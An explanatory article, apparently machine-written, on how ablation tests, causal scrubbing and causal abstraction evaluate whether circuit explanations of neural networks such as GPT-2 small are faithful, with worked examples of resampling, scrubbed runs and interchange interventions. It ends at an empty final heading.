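# Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction as tests of faithful explanations of neural networks

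## What is an ablation test, and why might it mislead?

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are two methods for testing explanations of the steps by which a neural network performs a task. Each method turns an explanation into a set of permitted changes to the network's internal activity and a prediction of how each change should affect the output. Researchers then make the changes and compare the results with the predictions. Both methods refine the ablation test, an older and simpler practice in which a researcher disables one part of a network and measures how the network's behaviour changes.

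### Activations, graphs and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, so a working network comes without an explanation of how it works. The activation of an internal part is the value it takes on a given input, which is one number for a single neuron and a list of numbers for a larger part. In transformers, the design behind current language models, the larger parts that researchers study most are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, which process information at one position.

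A network's computational graph has the network's parts as nodes and an edge wherever one part's value feeds into another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this graph as a full causal account of how the network gets from input to output, but it is far too large for anyone to read. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, therefore looks for circuits, which are subgraphs that perform a particular task. The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of attention heads for this task, which they named indirect object identification (IOI).

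A proposed circuit can sound convincing and still be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the network actually performs, and researchers usually estimate it by intervening. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at that AI safety organisation introduced the method of the same name, describes the standard practice as "ablate, then measure". Run the network normally and record some score of its behaviour. Run it again on the same input with one part's activation replaced, let everything downstream recompute, and record the score again. In symbols, the effect of a part S on an input x is

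effect(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the network and M is the score. For the IOI task M is usually the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores that the model gives to "Mary" and to "John".

An ablation test can check whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Ablating a necessary circuit should spoil the behaviour, and ablating everything except a sufficient circuit should leave the behaviour intact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it meets both conditions, and that in practice a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Nanda and Lieberum tested necessity in a small network that does modular addition. They had proposed that the network relies on a few key frequencies, and its error rose sharply when they set those to zero,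 while zeroing other frequencies at random had no effect. Wang and colleagues tested sufficiency by ablating everything outside their IOI circuit, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablating a part of a network means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. A replacement is necessary because later parts need a number to compute with, and researchers have mostly used one of three kinds.

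- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the average that the part takes over a dataset.
- **Resampling ablation** sets it to the value that the same part takes on another input, drawn at random from the dataset.

Suppose a neuron takes the values 2, 8, 2 and 8 on the four inputs in a dataset, and a later unit computes how far that value is from 5. The later unit outputs 3 on every input.

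| Replacement | Neuron's value | Later unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 8 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 or 8 | 3 |

The neuron's value varies from input to input, but this variation has no effect later in the network. Yet zero ablation raises the output and mean ablation lowers it, so a researcher who used either would conclude that the neuron matters on these inputs. Resampling the neuron's value leaves the output unchanged. If the later unit had passed the neuron's value along unchanged, resampling would have produced the wrong value about half the time, and the researcher would have correctly concluded that the neuron carries information the network uses.

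For most parts of a network, there is no particular reason to treat zero as a neutral value. The mean is a better choice because it lies among the values that occur, but it may not match any of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre. Researchers have not settled on one choice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation as its main method, though it describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats the main experiments with the mean as a check.

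### The off-distribution worry

A network's natural distribution consists of the activations it produces on unmodified inputs from the dataset. An internal state that does not occur there is off-distribution. Training adjusts the network only on the states that training inputs produce, so it does not directly constrain what the later layers do with other states.

Ablation results are hard to interpret because the researcher observes only the change in behaviour and wants to treat it as a measure of the part's role. If the altered state never occurs naturally, the change may instead reflect disruption the replacement causes in later layers, which a different replacement might not have caused. An irrelevant part can look important because its replacement disrupts those layers, or an important part can look irrelevant because its replacement happens to leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

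Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make this worry more precise by separating two effects of ablation. Deletion removes the information that the original activation carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information through the new value. A spoofed value may lead the later layers to compute as they would for some other input, or it may contradict what the intact parts still carry, making later activations incoherent in ways that training had no chance to correct. Only the effect of deletion reflects what the part contributes. In the four-input example, the part carried no relevant information to delete, so the whole effect of zero and mean ablation came from spoofing.

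The same worry arose earlier for explanations that rank the features of an input. The usual check was to delete the top-ranked pixels and measure how far a classifier's accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on the degraded images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the original classifier was trained on. Retraining helps much less when testing a network's internal parts, because it produces a different network from the one being explained.

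### The case for resampling

Redwood Research suggests that researchers who say a part of a network does not matter mean that its activation encodes no information relevant to the task. The behaviour may still depend on the activation having its usual range and spread, but not on which particular input produced it. Almost nobody means the stronger claim that the network never uses the activation. The right test of that claim would be to replace the activation with an enormous number, which would break almost any real network. Resampling closely matches what researchers do mean, because the replacement has all the usual properties of the part's activations except a connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation instead test how a slightly different network would behave with the part deleted.

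The post lists three problems this mismatch causes. One, already described, is that both methods take the network off-distribution "in an unprincipled manner". Redwood allows that zero ablation is a little more reasonable for a network trained with dropout, which switches parts off at random during training, though it is rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally.

Ablation can also affect the measured score arbitrarily. Suppose a network happens to predict larger numbers when a certain module is set exactly to its mean, a state that training never constrained, and that the module is irrelevant to the inputs under study. Mean ablation will make the module look useful if the network tends to guess too high on those inputs, because the error grows, and harmful if it tends to guess too low, because the error shrinks.

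Zero and mean ablation can also mislead because they remove variation in a module's output. In an example that Redwood calls somewhat unrealistic, a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, learned its task under dropout. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but when dropout zeroes M2, it falls back on M3 and does almost as well. M2's mean output is zero, so zero and mean ablation are the same. Both trigger the fallback, so performance barely changes and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling instead gives the network a normal-looking but wrong value from M2. This doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops, correctly showing that the network relies on M2 every time it runs.

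Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do not accept that these arguments rule out mean ablation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small OpenAI models with most weights fixed at zero and tested circuits in them by freezing every node outside the circuit at its mean. They argue that an off-distribution value can matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that it should then lower the score far more often than raise it. They add that unpredictable effects likewise introduce noise and lower scores on average. In response to the argument from variation, they report that ablating the circuit itself does destroy performance.

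The reply is partly right. If the errors mostly count against a hypothesis, passing the test is some evidence for it. But in the three-module network the errors count in the hypothesis's favour, and the second check may not catch them. A researcher who prunes with mean ablation could arrive at the circuit M1 and M3. That circuit performs well alone, and removing it severely harms the network's performance if the network needs M1. The circuit therefore passes both tests even though it leaves out M2, the module the network normally uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. They also found, in early experiments, that replacing irrelevant nodes with values drawn from their natural distribution was a much harder test to pass than replacing them with the mean. This could be because mean ablation is too lenient or because resampling itself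 damages the network.

Real models also have backup parts, including GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where resampling alone does not solve the problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well different rankings pick out the backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means and 0.691 with resampling. A ranking that scores heads conditionally on other ablations reached at least 0.941 with every type of replacement. These results don't refute the argument, because they are about finding M3, while Redwood's example is about misjudging M2. They do suggest that when parts are redundant, the choice of which parts to ablate together can matter more than the choice of replacement.

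### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson instead ask how well the network could have done on the task without this part. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant a* that minimises the expected loss between the ablated network's output and the original network's output over the task's inputs. In practice, they find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent, in many small steps that each reduce the loss. In the four-input example, a* would be 2 or 8, and the measured effect would be zero.

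No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the constant a*. A random replacement, such as a resampled activation, has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses from each value it might take. That average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses, and no constant has a smaller loss than a*. Any damage that another method does beyond this minimum must therefore be spoofing, since a constant carries no information about the input either.

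The spoofing is large by this measure. Li and Janson found that, for the median attention head or MLP block on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Resampling tended to do more excess damage than mean ablation, though it was supposed to improve on it. This is probably because an activation borrowed from another prompt carries that prompt's content. A head that should carry "Mary" now carries someone else's name, which conflicts with the information from the original sentence in the rest of the network.

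Whether optimal ablation is the better test depends on the question. Applied to the three-module network, it would pick a constant that lets M3 take over, so M2 would appear to hardly matter. That is the right answer to Li and Janson's question, because the network could do nearly as well without M2, but the wrong answer to Redwood's, which is about what the network does when nobody interferes. The definition also doesn't restrict a* to values that the part naturally takes.

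Resampling can also miss information that is the same for every input in the pool. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew the right explanation in advance. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in its graph carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge is included in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge is left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

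A researcher who resamples must therefore decide which inputs may supply the replacement, and both formal methods make this choice explicit. In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis specifies which inputs count as equivalent for each part, and the test swaps activations only as those equivalences allow. Causal abstraction also takes its replacements from real inputs, and predicts how each swap should change the output. Each replacement value is then one that the part takes naturally, but the network may never produce the combination of values on its own. It remains open whether such rules remove the off-distribution worry or move it into the choice of which inputs count as equivalent.

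## How does causal scrubbing test a hypothesis?

Causal scrubbing turns an explanation into a set of activation swaps that should leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Miller and colleagues give the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If it does only that, a researcher should be able to replace its activation on 4 with its activation on 10 without changing the output. If the output does change, the node carries some other information that the network uses.

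A full explanation covers many nodes and permits many such swaps. Redwood Research calls a hypothesis an "intervention blacklist" because it rules out certain swaps and allows all the others. Every run combines as many permitted swaps as possible. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris later explained that the aim was to get a single number for the whole explanation, and that no simpler procedure seemed able to provide one.

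### The parts of a hypothesis

The behaviour under test is an average score over a dataset, usually the loss, which is a measure of error that training reduces. Computing the loss requires the correct answer, so each item in the dataset pairs an input with its label, and the computational graph includes the step that compares the network's output with the label.

A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

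- G is a computational graph of the network, including the score.
- I is a second and usually much smaller graph, the interpretation. Its nodes compute features that a person can name, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- c is the correspondence, which matches each node of I with a node of G.

The correspondence c must map each node of I to a different node of G, and an edge between two nodes of I requires an edge between their counterparts in G. (This makes c an injective graph homomorphism.) It must also map the input of I to the input of G, and the output of I to the output of G. The matched nodes of G therefore form a set of paths from input to output, much like a circuit. Under the hypothesis, the rest of G is unimportant, meaning that it carries no information the behaviour depends on.

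Redwood Research gives the example of a small network that receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C process the numbers and feed a fourth node, D. The last step scores D's value against the label. In the proposed interpretation, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Under this interpretation, C and the third number are unimportant, and the second number is unimportant to A, even if the network passes it to A.

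The correspondence matches A with a feature but doesn't specify which activations of A mean "yes". A "yes" might be encoded as a large value, a small value or a direction in a vector. This makes hypotheses much easier to write down, since a researcher often has a good idea of what a part detects long before knowing how its activation encodes the result.

The interpretation doesn't have to produce the right label. If the network relies on a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, a good interpretation contains the same rule, and the hypothesis implies that the network makes mistakes on inputs where the rule fails.

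### Rewriting the network's graph

G must compute the same result as the network on every input, but it doesn't need the same layout. This lets researchers state claims that the usual diagram of a network cannot express. They can split an attention layer into its heads, split an activation into the part along a chosen direction and the rest, or merge nodes. For a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced, Redwood Research reduced the network to five computations, one of which combined everything the hypothesis treated as unimportant.

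A more powerful rewrite splits an activation into an estimate and a residual. If a(x) is a node's activation on input x, and φ(x) is a researcher's formula for what that activation should be, then

a(x) = φ(x) + [a(x) − φ(x)].

The two sides are equal for any formula φ. In the bracket-checking network, one attention head seemed to compute the proportion of brackets that are open, and φ translated that proportion into a predicted output for the head. Under the hypothesis, φ(x) was the important term and the residual was unimportant. Swapping in the residual from another input does little damage if the formula is good, but performance falls if the formula is poor, because the residual then contains information that the network needs.

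The estimate-and-residual rewrite is especially useful for quantities that vary continuously. Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs on which the interpreted value is exactly equal, and two inputs rarely agree exactly on a continuous quantity, so without the rewrite there would be almost nothing to swap. Redwood Research has also experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis can give some swaps more weight than others, so that close matches can count, but reports that conceptual problems remain. It also concedes that the approach is inconsistent, because the method is as strict as possible about which swaps to allow, while in practice researchers accept hypotheses that don't fully preserve performance.

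One advantage of resampling is that every replacement is a value the part takes on some input. Rewriting weakens this advantage. Suppose a node's activation is 7.2 on one input, where the formula gives 7.0, and 2.9 on another, where the formula gives 3.0, so the residuals are 0.2 and −0.1. Swapping the second residual into the first run gives the node a total of 6.9, which it may not take on any input.

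*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the post by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, says that such rewrites look innocuous but calls them "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". A rewrite only has to give the same results as the original, which is a weak requirement. A table that lists the right output for every input meets it, although the table has none of the network's intermediate steps. An explanation of the rewritten graph explains the network only if the rewrite preserves the steps that the researcher wants to understand, and the test does not check this.

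### Working back from the output

The algorithm draws a reference input at random from the dataset. It then works backwards from the output, choosing at each node which inputs should supply the activations of that node's parents, the nodes that feed directly into it. A parent is important if I contains the corresponding edge, and unimportant otherwise.

For a node with reference input x, the procedure is as follows.

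1. If the node is the input node, return x.
2. Draw one random input from the dataset for all the node's unimportant parents, and give each of them its ordinary activation on that input.
3. For each important parent, find all the inputs in the dataset on which the parent's interpreted value is the same as on x. Draw one of them at random, make it the new reference input for that parent, and apply the whole procedure to the parent.
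4. Compute the node's activation from the activations of its parents, and pass it on.

The inputs in step 3 form an equivalence class, a set of inputs that give the parent the same value under the hypothesis. Step 3 repeats the procedure with a new reference input, so the algorithm draws a fresh replacement at every level of the graph.

In the three-number example, suppose that the reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". D represents whether at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. This is true of (5, 6, 7), so the algorithm draws another input for which it is true, say (8, 0, 4), as the reference for D's parents. For A, the algorithm then draws an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 2, 9), because the first number in (8, 0, 4) is 8. For B, it draws one whose second number is *not* greater than 3, such as (6, 3, 5), because the second number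 in (8, 0, 4) is 0. C is unimportant, so the algorithm can draw any input for it.

The numbers that feed A and B undergo the same treatment. Only the first number matters to A, so A keeps the 4 and takes its other two numbers from a random input. B keeps only the 3. One possible result is this:

| Node | Feature that must match | Numbers the node receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | First number greater than 3: yes | (4, 7, 1) |
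| B | Second number greater than 3: no | (2, 3, 8) |
| C | None | (0, 5, 2) |

D computes its activation from these three, and the last step scores the result against the label "true". None of the numbers in the reference input remains. B represents a different answer from the one it would have given for the reference input, since 6 is greater than 3. The swaps have preserved only the fact that at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. If the hypothesis is correct, that is enough for the network to give the right answer.

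In step 2, the unimportant parents of a node all share one random input, and a different node's unimportant parents get a separate draw. The hypothesis doesn't specify this rule. Redwood Research introduced the sharing because the result would otherwise depend on how the researcher drew the graph. Without sharing, an unimportant attention layer would receive one random input if drawn as a single node, but twelve if drawn as twelve heads.

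Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give further reasons for sharing one random input among parents. Suppose that one parent passes on a number and another passes on its negative. The two always cancel, so a hypothesis should be free to ignore them. With a shared random input of 3, their sum is 3 − 3 = 0. With separate inputs of 3 and 8, it is 3 − 8 = −5, a value that the next node never receives in normal operation. Similarly, if three parents compute the same quantity and the next node averages them, a shared input gives an average that occurs naturally, which three separate inputs generally do not.

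Drawing more inputs separately instead of sharing them makes the test stricter, but it also breaks more of the correlations the network was trained on and so puts the network in a more unusual state. Redwood Research acknowledges that there are other reasonable ways to make this choice.

### One copy of the input for every path

A scrubbed run computes A, B and C from three different inputs, whereas an ordinary run computes every part of the network from the same input. This is possible because the treeified graph gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input.

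Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the construction with a network of two layers, each of which adds its output to whatever it receives, as the layers of a transformer do. Writing L₁ and L₂ for the layers, the network computes

G(x) = L₂(L₁(x) + x) + L₁(x) + x.

The input appears four times because there are four paths to the output: through both layers, through the second only, through the first only, and past both. The treeified graph gives each appearance its own name:

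G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = L₂(L₁(x₃) + x₂) + L₁(x₁) + x₀.

When all four copies are the same, this is the original network. A researcher can replace x₃ alone to test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output. That test is impossible in the original graph because both the second layer and the output use the same value, L₁(x), so replacing it would also change the first layer's direct contribution to the output.

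Every swap in causal scrubbing amounts to choosing values for the copies of the input in such a tree. Replacing a node's activation with its activation on another input is the same as replacing every copy upstream of the node with that other input. The algorithm chooses as randomly as the hypothesis allows, a property that Redwood Research states formally in terms of entropy.

A scrubbed run need not correspond to any single state of the original network. In the formula above, the second layer receives one value from the first layer, and the output receives another. An ordinary run cannot produce that combination, even if each value is natural on its own. Treeifying the graph lets researchers test more precise claims, but it also creates more ways for a test to be off-distribution.

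Causal scrubbing can also require a lot of compute. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, because a path can go through the layer or around it. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which makes 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million, even without dividing the layers into heads or word positions. The algorithm never builds the whole tree, but it visits each important node once for every important path from that node to the output. In the worst case, the compute therefore grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, as Redwood Research confirmed in the discussion below its post.

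The amount of computation depends on I rather than on the full network, because each unimportant parent needs only its activation from an ordinary run and doesn't lead to further branching. Testing the most detailed hypothesis about the bracket-checking network meant combining up to 51 inputs in a run, 42 of them for a single head whose input the hypothesis split by position.

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose, is a special case of causal scrubbing that takes less compute. Its hypotheses classify paths as important or unimportant, but don't specify which inputs are equivalent at a node. Each run therefore needs only the reference input, which feeds all the important paths, and one random input, which feeds all the others. Path patching can show where the relevant information travels, but not what the information is. According to Barez and colleagues, ACDC, a program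 that searches for circuits, applies the same operation to one edge at a time. It works back from the output and discards every edge whose replacement changes the score by less than a chosen threshold.

### From scrubbed runs to a score

The scrubbed expectation is the average score over many scrubbed runs, each with a new reference input. If the hypothesis is correct, this average should be close to the unmodified network's average score on the dataset. Redwood Research measures faithfulness by the gap between the two averages, but notes that a small gap doesn't guarantee a good hypothesis.

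A gap of 0.3 in loss means little without a scale, so researchers usually report the percentage of loss recovered:

% recovered = 100 × (E_scrubbed − E_shuffled) / (E_model − E_shuffled).

E_scrubbed is the scrubbed expectation, and E_model is the average score of the unmodified network. E_shuffled is the average score with shuffled labels, where each output is scored against the label of a random input. An unmodified network scores 100%. The hypothesis that the network's output is unrelated to its input scores 0%, because scrubbing under that hypothesis is the same as shuffling the labels. Scores below 0% and above 100% are possible.

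This example, invented for illustration, is small enough to work out by hand. The inputs are two independent bits, p and q, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network computes p OR q, which is 1 unless both bits are 0. The label is also p OR q and the score is accuracy, so the unmodified network scores 1.0.

Under the first hypothesis, both bits matter and the output represents p OR q. The algorithm may replace the reference input (0, 1) with (1, 0) or (1, 1), because all three give the same result, but it must then keep both bits of the replacement. The output is always right, so the scrubbed accuracy is 1.0 and the hypothesis recovers 100%.

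According to the second hypothesis, only p matters. The algorithm preserves p and takes q from a random input.

| p | q | Label | Output after scrubbing | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When p is 1, q doesn't affect the output. When p is 0, the output is the random q, which matches the label half the time. The four cases are equally likely, so the scrubbed accuracy is 0.75.

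For the shuffled baseline, both the output and the label are 1 with probability 3/4, and shuffling makes them independent. They agree with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. The second hypothesis therefore recovers

(0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 1/3,

or about 33%. The test correctly detects that the network uses q.

The second hypothesis may not deserve a third of the credit, because always answering 1 would also be right 75% of the time. Against that baseline, the hypothesis recovers nothing. Shuffling gives a lower baseline because the shuffled outputs still include zeros, which are now in the wrong places.

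The difference can be much larger when the score is a loss, because confident mistakes raise a loss sharply. Take a network that chooses between two equally common answers and always gives the right one a probability of 99%. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, is 0.01. Shuffling the labels raises this to 2.31. A hypothesis with a scrubbed loss of 0.69 then recovers 70%. A model that gives both answers 50% every time would have that loss, but so would a scrubbed network that is as confident as before and right about 85% of the time. The percentage alone doesn't show which of these the scrubbed network is closer to.

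Chan and colleagues knew that shuffling gives a worse loss than a well-calibrated guess. They chose shuffling because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and they describe the percentage more as an arithmetic aid than as a meaningful fraction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that when a network is confident and usually correct, even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100% on this kind of scale. They suggest using, as a comparison, the loss of a model whose predictions reflect only how common each answer is. A few months after the post appeared, one author commented that what they most regretted about the project was being too sure of what these numbers meant.

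The formula also compares averages, so the scrubbed network's performance matters only overall. Path patching instead measures how much each run differs from the original, then averages the differences. The two agree in the OR example because the unmodified network is always right, so swaps can only hurt. They give different results when swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others.

### What a good score establishes

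A researcher who matches A with the feature "the first number is greater than 3" usually means that A represents this feature. Redwood Research points out that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim, because it uses the interpretation only to sort inputs into equivalence classes. A good score is evidence that inputs in the same class are interchangeable at that node with respect to the average score, but not that the network encodes the concept the researcher used to describe the class.

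In the OR example, one researcher might say that a node represents "p is 1" and another that it represents "p is 0". Both descriptions sort the inputs into the same two groups, so they permit the same swaps and get the same score. The same is true of any two features that always occur together in the dataset, even if they mean different things.

A good score is weak evidence for a hypothesis that permits few swaps. If every node in the hypothesis represents the entire input, no two different inputs are equivalent, so the algorithm never changes anything and the hypothesis scores 100% for any network. A more reasonable hypothesis can have the same problem when its classes of equivalent inputs are very small. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web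 text probably contains only one such sequence, so the algorithm has nothing to swap it with and can't test the prediction.

For the same reason, causal scrubbing can detect a hypothesis that treats too many inputs as equivalent, but not one that treats too few as equivalent. Suppose that a network copies p and that the label is also p. The hypothesis that both p and q matter would still score 100%, because the algorithm would preserve q even though the network ignores it.

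One way to catch such errors would be to swap activations between inputs from *different* classes and check that the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. When a reader of Redwood Research's post suggested this, one of its authors replied that it might be a good idea, but that the swaps could take the network so far off-distribution that even a correct hypothesis would fail. Causal abstraction tests hypotheses mainly through swaps of this kind.

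## How does causal abstraction test a hypothesis?

Causal abstraction makes the same change inside the network and inside the hypothesis, then checks whether the results agree. The change is allowed to alter the answer, because the hypothesis is a working model that can compute what the new answer should be.

A researcher can change something inside the network, run the network to the end, and then translate its state into the hypothesis's terms. Or the researcher can translate the change first, make it in the hypothesis, and run the hypothesis to the end. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes these as two routes from the detailed model to the simple one. If the hypothesis is good, both routes give the same result.

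### The commuting equation

Causal abstraction applies to causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. A network's computational graph and the graph in a hypothesis are both causal models. An intervention on a causal model fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the other variables' mechanisms unchanged.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write L for the low-level model, here the network, and H for the high-level model, here the hypothesis. Their central requirement is

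τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

"L after i" means the values of all the network's variables after intervention i. The function τ translates those values into values for H's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on H. When the equation holds for every intervention that ω can translate, H is an exact transformation of L.

The idea of causal abstraction came from outside AI. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues asked when a detailed model and a coarse model can describe the same system. In their example of a coarse model that fails, doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but the total combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL by the same amount count as the same intervention in the coarse model, but they change the risk of heart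 disease in opposite directions.

Beckers and Halpern showed that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. The equation is a weak test when it covers few interventions. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and only one input occurs, any two models are exact transformations of each other. Choosing ω freely also lets mismatched models pass. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. If "set X₁" in the first model may translate to "set both" in the second, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ and require τ to reach every state of the high-level model.

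### Alignments and value merge

An alignment defines the translation. It assigns each variable X of the hypothesis a group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and puts any remaining network variables in a leftover group. It also gives each X an alignment map, a function that computes the value of X from its group's activations. H is a constructive abstraction of L when the commuting equation holds under this translation. The translation covers only interventions that set whole groups, because setting only part of a group has no counterpart in H.

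Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any alignment. They illustrate them with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It computes

- Y₁ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative,
- Y₂ = x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative,
- Y₃ = x₁ + x₂,

and outputs Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For the inputs 7 and 4, the three values are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7.

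**Marginalization** removes variables from the description. Without Y₃, Z depends directly on x₁ + x₂. **Variable merge** combines several variables into one. Here, Y₁ and Y₂ become a single variable Y with the value (3, 0). **Value merge** treats different values of a variable as the same. Y then becomes "yes" if the first number is at least as large as the second and "no" otherwise, and Z selects the first or second number accordingly.

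Value merge produces the equivalence classes. The inputs (7, 4) and (9, 4) give Y the values (3, 0) and (5, 0). Value merge maps both to "yes", so the two inputs are equivalent at Y, and swapping their activations there should make no difference.

Geiger and colleagues present the final model as a constructive abstraction, and it gives the right output on every unmodified input. But suppose a researcher keeps the inputs at 7 and 4 and sets Y to (5, 0). Under the hypothesis, Y still means "yes", so the output should be 7. The network instead outputs ½(5 + 0 + 11) = 8, because it uses the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its sign.

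A different value merge does satisfy the equation. Only the sum of Y₁ and Y₂ affects the output, so (3, 0) and (0, 3) can be merged into one value, which makes Y the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|. The two explanations agree on every ordinary run. A swap can distinguish them only by pairing the inputs with a difference that those inputs never produce. A researcher who rejects such states as evidence therefore cannot use interventions to tell the explanations apart.

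### Interchange interventions

With an interchange intervention, a researcher doesn't have to write down an alignment map for each internal variable, which would be difficult because researchers rarely know how a network encodes a value. The researcher instead runs the network on a base input while fixing some activations to the values they take on a source input, then makes the corresponding swap in the hypothesis with the same two inputs.

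*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, stores S at a particular location, and then adds c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. To test the hypothesis, the researcher copies the activation at the proposed location from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

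For a swap at S alone, causal scrubbing would use only sources where S is also 3, and the output should stay at 6 if the hypothesis is correct.

| Source | S on the source | Predicted output | Permitted in causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 8) | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| (0, 3, 5) | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | No |

S matches in only 6.7% of the million possible pairs of base and source. Causal abstraction can also use the other pairs, so it can catch some errors that causal scrubbing misses. For example, causal scrubbing cannot reject the claim that the location holds the entire input, because that claim permits no swaps there. If the claim were true, an interchange intervention with the base and source above would make the network output 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. A network that stores only a + b there outputs 12, so the claim fails.

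A single successful swap proves little. If the location held b + c instead, the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the same source with the base (1, 3, 5), which distinguishes the two possibilities. The network should output 14 if the location holds S = a + b, and 12 if it holds b + c.

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network produces the output the hypothesis predicts. If the location held b + c, the hypothesis that it holds a + b would have an IIA of 6.7%. A hypothesis can have a low IIA even when the network adds perfectly, because the network's ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on where it stores the intermediate sum.

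When there are few possible inputs, researchers can check every swap. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network for the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, each recording whether one of the pairs matches. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 base–source pairs for each variable and 531,441 combinations for swapping both at once. The network's output matched the hypothesis's prediction every time. Swapping both at once is a stricter test, because if a network holds several copies of a value, its output may not change when only one copy does.

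Interchange interventions define the alignment maps implicitly. The activation at the proposed location on (4, 5, 6) must map to S = 9, because that is the value of S under the hypothesis for that input. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of S, no consistent map exists and the hypothesis is false. An activation that no input produces maps to no value of S, so the test never uses it.

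As with resampling ablation, the swap can produce an unnatural combination of activations. After the swap in the example, S is 9 and c is 3, as on the input (4, 5, 3). The network can reach this state without intervention if the location holds only S. But if the location also holds some information about c, that information reflects a value of 6 while the rest of the network has 3, a combination that no input produces.

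### Three choices behind a score

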